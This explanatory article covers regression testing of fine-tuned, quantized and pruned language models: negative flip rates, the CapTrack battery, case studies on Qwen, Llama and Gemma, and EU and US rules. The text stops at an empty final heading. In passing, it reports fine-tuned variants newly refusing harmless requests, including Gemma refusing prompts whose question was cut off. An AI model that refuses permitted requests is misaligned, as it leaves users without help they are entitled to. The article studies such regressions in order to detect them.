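# Regression testing of fine-tuned and compressed language models with out-of-distribution tasks

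## What can go wrong when a working model is fine-tuned or compressed?

After changing a program, software engineers rerun tests that it passed before to check that the old features still work. This is called regression testing, and developers of large language models do something similar. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers called weights. Developers usually change these weights after a model is in use. They may train the model further on medical questions, or shrink it so that it runs on a cheaper machine, and each time the new version replaces one that people already rely on.

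The model before the change is the reference model, and the changed one is the variant. A regression is anything that the reference model did acceptably and the variant does worse. Examples include a newly wrong answer, a reply in English to a question in French, and a refusal of a harmless request. Many regressions are silent. The variant still returns fluent text, no program crashes, and the score that the developer watches stays level or rises because it measures the task the change was made for. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that after training on nutrition data, Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, scored higher on nutrition but acknowledged non-food queries as such only 10.7% of the time, down from 99.6%.

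To find such losses, developers run the original and modified models on a fixed set of test tasks, called a battery. They choose tasks unlike the data used in fine-tuning or compression.

### How the changes work

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with the responses they want and adjusts the weights in many small steps to make each token of those responses more probable. The model uses the same weights for translation, arithmetic and everything else, but the training objective covers only the fine-tuning examples. It therefore doesn't penalize a step that improves those examples and damages the model's French. Researchers call the result catastrophic forgetting, which *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes as a loss of competence at one task through later fine-tuning on another. In a comparison on one model of 3 billion parameters,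 *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning learned the new task faster than reinforcement learning (training by reward instead of by example) but disrupted more of the model's existing internal circuits.

Preference optimization starts from comparisons: of two responses to a prompt, which is better? In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to many such judgements, then train the language model to earn a high reward while penalizing its KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far the two sets of next-token probabilities lie apart. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the ideal solution is the old model "tilted" by the reward:

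$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference model's probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalizes drift from the reference model. A small $\beta$ allows a strong shift toward high-reward responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is designed to reach the same solution without a separate reward model. Both methods are weakest on cases the preference comparisons don't cover, because nothing there ties the reward to what people want. Researchers call the resulting loss of abilities the "alignment tax", and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) collects several cases. The loss need not grow smoothly. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) varied $\beta$ in DPO and found sharp, non-monotonic changes in capability, some of them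 persistent, so a developer who changes $\beta$ even slightly has reason to rerun the whole test battery.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) limit which numbers the training may change, and they work with either kind of training data. The developer freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that a layer computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx.$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, $A$ and $B$ together hold 131,072, less than 1% of that. The model can lose old abilities even though the old weights are still there, because the layer adds $BAx$ to its output for every input $x$, whether or not $x$ resembles the fine-tuning data. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard LoRA has no mechanism to stop this addition from interfering with earlier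 knowledge. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) builds on earlier evidence that adapter training can interfere by giving a weight matrix strong new directions that match none of the original ones, and that scaling those directions back restores some of the old behaviour.

Training adapters often causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports results for BERT-base, a small text-classification model from Google, trained on one task after another. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA adapters. But average accuracy at the end was also lower with the adapters, 59.5% against 64.5%, because the model had learned less.

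Compression has a different aim. Nobody wants to teach the model anything, and ideally no output would change.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit weight may be reduced to 4 bits, which allow only 16 possible values. In common schemes, a small block of weights shares one scale factor, and the software rounds each weight to the nearest level that the scale allows. This shrinks a model of 8 billion parameters from about 16 gigabytes to a little over 4. But rounding changes nearly every weight slightly, and the errors pass from layer to layer. A single unusually large weight stretches the scale of its block, so the other weights in the block are rounded more coarsely. Many methods therefore run sample text, called calibration text, through the model and choose the rounding that changes each layer's output least on that text. This choice doesn't account for inputs that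 look nothing like the calibration text.

Pruning removes individual weights or whole layers. The simplest rule removes the smallest weights. Other rules also consider how large a weight's inputs typically are on a calibration text, so a weight that matters only for Hungarian grammar can rank very low when that text is a sample of English web pages.

Distillation trains a student model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce a teacher model's outputs on a chosen set of prompts. Here the teacher is the reference model and the student is the variant. Distillation doesn't directly teach the student abilities that the prompts don't exercise, and a smaller student may lack the capacity to learn everything the teacher can do.

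Developers also combine these changes, for instance by merging an adapter into the weights and then quantizing the result to 4 bits. Each step can degrade the model too little to cause concern, but the combined loss can be large enough to matter. This is a reason to compare the finished variant with the model that users had before, not only with the previous step.

### Out-of-distribution relative to what?

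In machine learning, "out-of-distribution" usually describes data unlike a model's training data. For regression testing, it is more useful to compare only with the data used to fine-tune or compress the model. By that definition, a school algebra problem is out-of-distribution for a variant fine-tuned on nutrition but not for one fine-tuned on mathematics. The original training text probably contained plenty of algebra, which is why the reference model can solve the problem and why a variant could lose that ability.

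For a quantized or pruned model, a task is out-of-distribution if it differs from the calibration text. If the developer calibrated on English encyclopedia articles, Python code and long conversations in Korean are both out-of-distribution. The distinction doesn't apply to a method that simply rounds every weight to the nearest level, because it uses no calibration text.

Whether a task is out-of-distribution is also a matter of degree, and a single item (one question or task in the battery) can be partly familiar and partly unfamiliar to the model. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* uses a test called MathIF, in which the model must solve a mathematics problem while obeying an extra constraint, such as writing only in lowercase letters. A variant fine-tuned on mathematics has been trained on similar problems but not on the constraint, and it must handle both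 correctly to give a good response.

A test battery that is out-of-distribution for one round of fine-tuning may not be for the next. If a developer adds general chat examples to the fine-tuning data to prevent forgetting, part of the battery may now resemble that data. Good results on that part are then weak evidence of how the model performs on tasks the data left out.

### Counting flips

Suppose that a developer runs a battery of 1,000 items on both models and marks each answer right or wrong. Every item then falls into one of four cells:

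| | Variant right | Variant wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Reference right** | 700 | 60 | 760 |
| **Reference wrong** | 40 | 200 | 240 |
| **Total** | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

The reference model scores 76% and the variant 74%. Behind that difference of two points, 100 items changed sides. These are flips, and the flip rate is 10%. The 60 items that went from right to wrong are negative flips. With $N$ items in the battery, the negative flip rate is

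$$\text{NFR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{reference right on } i \text{ and variant wrong on } i\big]=\frac{60}{1000}=6\%.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

The change in score is the number of positive flips minus the number of negative ones, here 40 − 60 = −20 items. The two scores alone leave the rest wide open. Scores of 76% and 74% are compatible with as few as 20 negative flips, if the variant gained nothing, and with as many as 260, if every one of the variant's errors were new. Only item-by-item records from both models settle which it was. (Compressed models in particular can flip many answers while the total barely moves.)

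Published rates do not all use the same denominator. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of items the reference model got right, which turns the 6% into 60/760, or 7.9%. This is the share of previously correct answers that the variant gets wrong, which is what a user would want to know. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, also divide by the number of errors the variant makes. That gives 60/260, so 23% of the variant's errors are ones the reference model did not make.

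On a multiple-choice test, a lucky guess before the change followed by an unlucky one after it looks like a loss of knowledge. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) subtracts an estimate of these accidental flips. The method assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. If the 1,000 items had four options each, there would be one lucky guess for every three wrong ones, so the reference model's 24% of wrong answers would imply another 8% right by luck. Multiplying that 8% by the variant's 26% error rate gives an estimated accidental flip rate of about 2.1%, and subtracting this leaves a corrected negative flip rate of 3.9%. The independence assumption is doubtful for a lightly quantized model, which will often repeat the original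 model's guess. In that case the correction subtracts too much.

A flip also doesn't prove that the model has lost knowledge. Harmon and colleagues describe how a model specialized for programming may answer a question about a US president and then continue into code. This makes the answer hard for the grader to find, and a user would still consider the added code a regression.

### Where the idea came from

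Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, borrowed the word "regression" from the software industry and introduced the negative flip rate for image classifiers. They compared two copies of the same network, trained on the same pictures from different random starting weights. Both scored 78.3%, but they differed on 10.4% of the test pictures. If each copy was right on half of those pictures, replacing one with the other would cause new errors on 5.2% of the test pictures with no gain in overall accuracy.

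The same thing happens with text. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) replaced BERT-based classifiers with newer ones. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.4 points, but the negative flip rate was at least 1.98% across the tasks and updates they benchmarked. On one task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, a larger model's negative flip rate was about eight times its net gain in accuracy. Cai and colleagues later found the same problem in parsers, programs that turn a sentence into a grammatical or logical structure.

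This research overlaps only partly with the study of catastrophic forgetting. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) retrained classifiers on the old data plus new data. Keeping the old data prevents the drop in accuracy that researchers usually use to measure forgetting, but negative flips still appeared.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to generative language models. It studied what happens when developers fit task adapters to a base model and must retrain them for a new one. Moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2, two generations of Meta's open model, raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, from 72.74% to 72.91%. The negative flip rate, the share of items that went from right to wrong, was 10.27%. Since accuracy rose by 0.17 points, another 10.44%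 must have gone from wrong to right, so about one item in five changed for almost no net effect.

Echterhoff and colleagues also count a switch from one wrong answer to another as an inconsistency, reasoning that users learn to work around familiar mistakes. Summaries are rarely simply right or wrong, so they count a summary as worse if it is less similar to a human-written one than the old model's summary was. By that measure, 49% of summaries got worse between Llama 1 and Llama 2, even though the average score rose slightly. The 49% includes even the smallest decreases, so it should be read alongside their average size.

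The paper's remedy, also called MUSCLE, is a further round of adapter training. The method trains the adapter towards the new model's probabilities on tokens in the training examples that the adapter predicts correctly, and towards the old model's on those it gets wrong. On HellaSwag this cut negative flips by about 40% and raised accuracy to 79.53%.

Most of these experiments compare separately trained networks. A fine-tuned or quantized variant starts from the reference model's own weights, so one would expect fewer accidental flips, and the percentages above cannot serve as a baseline. The measure still applies to such variants and is still being adopted in new work. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses it to limit how many correct answers a model loses when it is allowed to decline to answer.

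### Why a software test suite does not carry over

Two practices from conventional regression testing don't work for language models. The first is to pair an input with the output that the specification requires and treat a single failure as evidence of a bug. The second, often possible with conventional software, is to trace which parts of a program a change affects and rerun only the tests for those parts.

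There is no specification for what a working model should do. Developers describe part of what they want in a prompt and rely on the model's defaults for the rest. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts that included some plausible requirements and omitted others, then checked which ones the outputs met. Models often satisfied unstated requirements, but those behaviours were fragile. Across model updates, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20 points of accuracy, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update of OpenAI's GPT-4o made it 48% less likely, on average, to produce output that a reader could skim. A developer who never thought to ask for skimmable text is unlikely to have tested for it.

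Testers also cannot check only the part that changed. Fine-tuning or rounding all the weights affects nearly every computation, so any output may change, including outputs that seem unrelated to the purpose of the change.

Even a good update will change some predictions for the worse. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) tested five models of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generation on detecting toxic comments and treated each pair as a possible update. Overall, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. Among updates that raised overall accuracy, 87.9% still broke at least one prediction. A test suite that raised an alarm for every newly failed item would therefore do so on almost every update. The paper proposes testing slices instead, which are groups of related items, each with its own threshold. An overall average is too coarse, since on one of the paper's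 datasets 90% of the regressions were in toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the items. *CASPER* (2026) builds on this proposal by automating the choice of slices.

Judging whether a model has passed a single test item is harder than with ordinary software. The same prompt can produce different text on different runs, and *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) notes that several differently worded outputs may all be valid, so exact-match checks are less reliable. Conventional tests remain useful for the ordinary code around a model and for programs the model generates, because testers can run them. *ReCatcher* (2025) tests generated Python code this way and also compares code quality and running time, since a program can pass its tests and still be slower than the one it replaces.

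The measured effect of an update can also depend on the prompt. Ma and colleagues found that, on the same comments, one update of GPT-3.5 lowered accuracy by 9.6 points with a bare instruction but raised it by 5.1 points when the prompt included two worked examples. A test battery with only one of these prompts would show only the loss or only the gain.

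## How is an out-of-distribution battery built and run?

To build a battery, a developer lists the data used to fine-tune or compress the model, then lists the abilities and behaviours those data don't cover, and picks a task and a scoring rule for each. The developer then chooses fixed prompts and software, runs the reference model and the variant on the same items, and saves every answer. Skipping a step can hide a real loss or show one that didn't happen.

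### Choosing the tasks

The first step is to list the data used to fine-tune or compress the model, because this determines which tasks are out-of-distribution. For a fine-tuned variant, the list should include every dataset in the mix, even those added to protect general abilities. For a quantized or pruned variant, it should describe the calibration text. *From Data to Device* (2026) presents ELMOD, a German-first model of 2.7 billion parameters for mobile devices. Its developers added GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, to the fine-tuning data and later reported the tuned model's GSM8K score. That score is reasonable for comparing small models, but it would be nearly worthless as a regression test, because practice on the same kind of problem could keep it high while other mathematical abilities got worse.

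The list should also describe the kinds of task in the training data by language, subject, answer format, input length, and whether conversations run over several turns. Searching the data only for a benchmark's name can miss training on similar tasks. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that developers now bring benchmarks into the training distribution by collecting look-alike examples and building practice environments that resemble the test.

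The next step is to write down everything the model does that is not on that list. Habits are easier to overlook than abilities such as translation or programming. They include how long the answers are and whether the model still returns JSON (a structured text format) that another program can read. Researchers have overlooked them too. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) tabulates 13 earlier studies of forgetting. Most measured factual knowledge, and none measured answer style, software tool use or whether a model keeps its commitments over several turns.

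Each entry then needs a task that the reference model can do. In *Industrial-Instruction*, Bakhtiari, Bashiri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on questions about Panasonic's technical documents. They also tested it on FailureSensorIQ, a benchmark about sensors and equipment faults. The model scored 0% on reworded FailureSensorIQ questions both before and after fine-tuning. Because the score could not fall any lower, the result is no evidence about forgetting.

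Developers should choose the scoring rule before they see any results, because different rules can turn the same results into a loss or a gain. On the original wording of the same benchmark, one variant's accuracy fell from 34% to 27%, while its macro-averaged F1, which balances wrong selections against missed ones, rose from 40% to 43%.

The task that the change was meant to improve needs to be scored separately from the battery. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026) had AI agents further train multimodal models, which handle images, sound or video as well as text. It reports accuracy on the target task separately from retention of other abilities. In 25 of 48 combinations of agent and task, the average result on the target task was worse than the original model's.

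### Keeping everything else the same

If two runs differ only in their weights, any difference in the results comes from the weights. In practice, several other things can differ, including the wording of the prompt.

*Represented but misread* (2026) compared several open models before and after post-training, the fine-tuning stages that follow a model's initial training, using d′, a measure of how well answers separate one kind of case from another. Across 18 comparisons, six declines remained significant after correction for multiple testing, but three of them disappeared under another version of the prompt. On textbook summaries, for instance, Qwen3's d′ fell by 0.57 with the main prompt but rose by 0.10 when the question came before the text. A developer should fix the wording in advance and use at least two wordings for any task that matters. A decline under only one wording is still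 a regression for people who phrase their requests that way, but it is weak evidence that the model has lost the ability.

A chat template is the fixed pattern of markers that software puts around each message so the model can tell the user's words from its own. If a tester runs the reference model with its proper template and the variant with a slightly different one, the variant may ramble or fail to stop, and the tester will blame the fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning itself used a new template, it is more useful to compare the models using the template that users will get with each, and then run the variant again with the old template to find out where a loss comes from.

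Decoding settings control how software picks each token from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 0, it always takes the most probable token, which removes most of the randomness between runs. Thede and colleagues used this setting throughout. However, it tests only one answer per prompt, while many products sample at a higher temperature and so also show users less probable answers. Another setting limits the length of the answer. A variant that reasons at greater length than the reference model can hit this limit before it reaches its answer, and a grader will mark that as an error of knowledge.

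Serving software, the program that runs the model, is the easiest of these to forget. Two programs can round intermediate results differently even with identical weights. When two possible next tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then diverges. A quantized variant often needs different low-level code from the original, so some of its flips may come from the software rather than the reduced precision. Running the reference model twice gives a baseline, because flips between those two runs are noise. The variant's flips mean little unless they outnumber the baseline flips.

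Both models must answer the same items. The reference model needs a fresh run because the score in its developer's announcement comes from someone else's prompts, settings and grading. A fresh run also lets testers match the two models' answers item by item. They need to save the individual answers as well as the totals so that they can count negative flips, regroup the items by language after a complaint from Brazil, or check whether the grader misread a correct answer. Storing 20,000 answers of a few hundred words each takes less than 100 megabytes.

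### CapTrack

Researchers at Thomson Reuters and several German institutions published CapTrack, a large public battery for out-of-distribution regression testing, in March 2026. CapTrack divides what a model does into three groups.

| Group | What it covers | Some of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | What the model can do when prompted well: knowledge, reasoning, use of supplied text, factual grounding, and robustness to rewording, new domains and other languages | MMLU-Pro (hard multiple-choice questions), HumanEval (programming), MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) |
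| WILL | What it does by default: willingness to answer, how much information it gives, length and formatting | HarmBench (harmful requests), ELI5 (open-ended explanations) |
| HOW | How it carries out instructions: constraints, output formats, tool calls, several turns, long documents, citations | IFEval (checkable instructions), BFCL (tool calls), QASPER (questions about research papers) |

Thede and colleagues argue that a completely new benchmark would take too much work and soon become obsolete, so they adapted 28 existing ones. To test robustness, they had another model reword questions from MMLU-Pro and GSM8K. To test output formats, they required answers to the same questions in two JSON layouts. They also took long prompts that end with a question, cut off the last 100 tokens to remove it, and checked whether the model refused or tried to respond.

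The paper reports about 19,300 samples in the whole suite. The listed benchmarks total 14,541, and the reworded and reformatted copies presumably make up most of the difference.

Because the tests use different scales, CapTrack reports each result relative to the reference model:

$$d = 100\% \times \frac{s_{\text{variant}} - s_{\text{ref}}}{s_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $s$ is the score, arranged so that higher is better. The designers call a decline of less than 1% "none", 1% to 5% "minor", 5% to 10% "moderate", 10% to 20% "major" and more than 20% "catastrophic". A fall from 80 points to 75 is a relative decline of 6.25%, which is moderate, while a fall from 20 to 15 is a decline of 25%, which is catastrophic. The designers acknowledge that using relative decline makes models with high starting scores look more stable.

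#### Seven models adapted to law and medicine

The researchers adapted seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, to law and, separately, to medicine. All seven had already had general instruction training, which is where a company adapting someone else's model usually starts. The researchers used instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, on 60,000 examples, half of them from the domain, and DPO on 126,000 preference comparisons, 40% of them from the domain. They also tried DPO after instruction tuning. Each run made one pass through its data.

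After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly higher on the usual checks, by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval. But its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%, a major decline on CapTrack's scale, and its answers became 4.3% less verbose. The training also brought little improvement on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The three adapted versions of the model scored between 0.8% below the original and 0.1% above it, though the researchers point out that a public benchmark may miss what the company wanted from the training. A developer who looked only at LegalBench, MMLU-Pro and IFEval would have had no reason to suspect any loss.

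Instruction tuning caused far more forgetting than DPO. The main experiments used different data for the two methods and a learning rate (the size of each training step) five times higher for instruction tuning, so Thede and colleagues ran another comparison with the same learning rate, number of examples and share of domain data. In that comparison, average forgetting was 12.7% with instruction tuning and about 2.5% with DPO. They attribute the gap to DPO's built-in comparison with the original model, which discourages drift. In a smaller experiment, GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, led to an average decline of roughly 4%, though the Llama model declined more in following instructions and keeping to output formats.

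The losses after instruction tuning varied widely between families. The table gives averages for the legal domain.

| Change after instruction tuning | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coverage of the key points in an answer | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Verbosity | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

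Qwen is not the safest choice for every task. Llama and Qwen models accounted for most of the multilingual losses, which reached 29.4% for Llama, while Gemma's multilingual scores hardly changed. Gemma lost 11.3% on knowledge and skills, mainly in mathematics and programming. Its score on the prompts with the missing question fell by 54.9% because it now tended to refuse. Larger models did not reliably forget less. The main exception was citations, where small models lost more.

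Finding facts in supplied text and staying faithful to them declined only slightly in all settings, and handling of long documents was largely stable. When a group declined, the detailed scores often showed where. For instance, models still cited sources in the right format but cited the wrong source more often.

Applying DPO after instruction tuning recovered part of the loss. In Llama, instruction following went from 13.5% below the reference to 1.7% below, and coverage from 14.1% below to 4.8% above. Thede and colleagues warn that such a recovery may be superficial. A padded answer will usually include more of the expected points, and so score higher on coverage, without being better.

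#### Can merging or adapters prevent the losses?

Model merging mixes the weights of the original model with those of the tuned one. In the simplest form the merged weights are

$$W_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,W_{\text{ref}} + \lambda\,W_{\text{tuned}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share given to the tuned model. The main experiments used TIES, a variation that here kept only the largest 10% of the weight changes. A higher $\lambda$ gave better legal performance and more forgetting. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers compared several other merging methods, including the simple one above, and none escaped the trade-off.

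Low-rank adapters behaved the same way. Raising the rank, which lets the adapter make more complex changes, improved legal performance and increased forgetting, as did raising the learning rate. These results fit the earlier finding on BERT-base, where adapters forgot less partly because they learned less. A low forgetting score is therefore hard to interpret without the target score beside it. (A variant identical to the reference model would forget nothing at all.)

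Changing the training data did not help any more consistently. Training on Tulu 3, a large general-purpose collection, instead of the legal mixture reduced some losses and worsened others. So did removing the general half of the legal mixture, which the designers had included to protect existing abilities. That half covered general knowledge, programming, reasoning, answering questions from several documents, and chat. Some of CapTrack was therefore not out-of-distribution for these variants by the definition used here, and the good results on finding facts in supplied text are less reassuring than they look.

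### How far can such scores be trusted?

Simple software can't easily check whether an explanation covers the important points, so CapTrack uses a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, as the judge for 14 of its 52 metrics. To limit subjective judgment, CapTrack splits each answer into single claims or reasoning steps, has the judge decide one narrow point at a time, and combines the decisions by a fixed rule. It doesn't tell the judge which model wrote the answer.

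The judge was chosen by comparing candidates on 100 answers per benchmark, all written by one unmodified Llama model. Agreement on those answers doesn't guarantee agreement on the shorter, plainer answers of a fine-tuned variant. A second check therefore recomputed the before-and-after changes with several judges. The results had an average standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points across judges. That is small compared with a decline of 30% but larger than the 1% threshold between "none" and "minor", so the choice of judge alone could change how a small change is classified.

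Sampling is another source of error. To limit the resources needed, CapTrack uses 500 of the 26,500 questions in SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, and 500 of the 325,000 in ELI5. Its designers chose the items with Scales++, a method for selecting small but informative subsets, and acknowledge that subsampling can make some estimates less stable. A subset may also miss a narrow loss of ability if none of its items test for it. A developer who finds a suspicious decline can run the full benchmark for that ability.

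The hardest question is whether a change in style is a regression. CapTrack counts shorter answers and fewer bullet points as forgetting, but many lawyers would welcome a shorter answer. Thede and colleagues, who built CapTrack, say that such changes may be good or bad depending on the use, and that models with large changes in default behaviour often perform as well as before when properly prompted.

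One of their own results suggests that the shorter answers were often worse. In a blind comparison on medical questions from an online forum, a judge compared each variant's answer with the original model's. It preferred the instruction-tuned variant's answer in 8.9% to 42.2% of cases, depending on the model. But language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers, and the judge was again GPT-4o-mini, so this is not independent proof.

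The prompts with the missing question raise a similar problem. The ideal response is to point out that there is no question. CapTrack's metric counts attempts to respond as good and refusals as bad, so the judge has to decide whether a reply such as "I can't answer without a question" is an attempt or a refusal. Gemma's 54.9% decline may include some sensible replies. Reading a few dozen of the stored answers would show whether it does.

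A company can avoid much of this argument by deciding before the run which direction of change counts as worse for each behaviour and how large a change it will accept. A tutoring service might reject a variant whose responses are 30% shorter, while a company whose tool fills in contract forms could ignore the difference.

### Checking a single benchmark

Many developers do much less than this and only measure accuracy on one general benchmark before and after the change. They often use MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from anatomy to law. Bakhtiari and colleagues describe this practice as widely adopted and followed it for two variants of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. One was trained on questions that a larger Qwen model wrote about Panasonic documents, and the other on questions written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

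A small drop in overall accuracy can come with a large drop in one subject. Bakhtiari and colleagues reported MMLU accuracy of 72.13% for the reference model, 70.87% for the variant trained on Qwen's questions (down 1.26 points) and 72.08% for the one trained on Claude's (down 0.05 points). They also listed the subjects that changed most. The first variant's accuracy on "moral scenarios" fell from 51.17% to 40.45%. That subject has 895 questions, so the variant lost a net 96 correct answers there, more than half of its net loss of about 177 on the whole test.

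A lower score on this subject may not mean that the model has become worse at moral judgement. The questions have an unusual format, in which each one describes two situations and each answer option combines a verdict on both. Bakhtiari and colleagues recommend reading the logs to check whether the model now states its answers differently. Either explanation could matter to users, but the remedies are different, and the stored answers are the only way to tell which explanation is right.

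The variant trained on Claude's questions also changed more on individual subjects than in its total score. It lost 5.45 points on public relations and 4.44 on anatomy, and gained 8 on "global facts". These subjects have few questions, and 5.45 points on public relations is six questions, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

Reporting all 57 MMLU subjects fixes only part of the problem, because every question is in English and multiple-choice, with four options. The results can't show whether a model has started to answer French questions in English or forgets an instruction from two turns earlier. Averaging over a broader battery can also hide losses. Thede and colleagues found that variants with almost no change in their overall average often had substantial losses in particular groups. Across their metrics, the median correlation between the changes in two abilities was only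 0.21 in absolute value, so a change in one ability poorly predicts a change in another.

MMLU is still useful as a quick first check because it costs little to run and is easy to grade. If a variant suddenly scores ten points lower, there is little reason to spend money on a larger battery before fixing the variant.

### When is a battery run?

A cautious developer runs the battery after every fine-tuning, merge, pruning or quantization, and also after a change of chat template or serving software, even though the weights stay the same. Since a full run takes time, the developer can use a small subset during training and save the rest for the release candidate. If the developer uses some items to choose between variants, they should keep others unused until the end, because the chosen variant may have scored higher partly by luck on the items used to choose it.

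In the European Union, whether the law requires new tests depends first on whether a modified model counts as a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the EU's AI Act, but they do not bind the courts. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below that threshold. A company that exceeds it has to document only the changes and the new training data.

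The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. The law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), explains that a provider's own later fine-tuning belongs to the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The provider must still keep the technical documentation up to date, including the information on testing. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate them and test them against deliberate attacks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), it can evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

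A compute threshold is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changes. The instruction tuning in the CapTrack study used 60,000 examples of at most 10,240 tokens each, at most 614 million in total. If the original model had trained on 15 trillion tokens, a threshold of one third would be 5 trillion, about 8,000 times as much. Yet this tuning cut the multilingual robustness of Llama models by 29.4%. Ordinary quantization involves no training and uses even less compute.

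In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an outside study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose comparing either the original and modified models' profiles of abilities or their answers to individual items, both of which a regression battery already produces. They treat compute and the amount of data as easier substitutes for measuring behaviour directly, but researchers would first have to check these substitutes against real changes in behaviour. They set no threshold for how much change makes a new model because they regard that as a question of policy and law. They also doubt that anyone will soon be able to guarantee in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model.

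California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Frontier models are those trained with the most compute, so the law doesn't cover a small firm that adapts an open model with 8 billion parameters. A frontier developer's routine fine-tune or 4-bit copy seems unlikely to count as substantially modified, but the phrase gives no number or clear cutoff.

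The law also requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. It mainly concerns catastrophe, which Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) summarizes as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A framework written for that purpose will mostly call for tests of dangerous abilities that a model may have gained, and need not cover the loss of ordinary abilities.

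European law comes closest to requiring a regression test in its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These rules apply to the complete system, not just the model. As Pacchiardi and colleagues explain, a change counts as a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. Once these rules apply, a company that replaces the model in its screening software with a 4-bit version will need to know whether the change affects compliance, even if making that version took little compute. Running both versions on the same applications is the most direct way to find out.

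## Can a model change while its score stays the same?

A model's answers can change while its score stays the same, because new errors on some items can cancel new successes on others. In the 1,000-item example, if another 20 answers had gone from wrong to right, 120 answers would have flipped and the score would not have changed.

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much the correct answers of two models with equal scores can overlap. If both models have accuracy $a$, the share of items that both get right can be anywhere from $\max(0,\,2a-1)$ to $a$. For two models that each score 60%, this range is 20% to 60% of the items, so they may share all of their correct answers or only a third of them. If each scores 95%, both get at least 90% of the items right, so equal scores are more reassuring on an easy test than on a hard one.

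A model's new errors and new correct answers can nearly cancel out, even when there are hundreds of each. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested quantized versions of two Cloudflare models that choose an answer from a fixed list. On 31,275 public questions, a 4-bit version of the larger model, Clef, got six fewer right than the original. It made 436 new errors and corrected 430 old ones. On another 134 questions, it replaced one wrong answer with another.

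### Why the gains and losses nearly cancel

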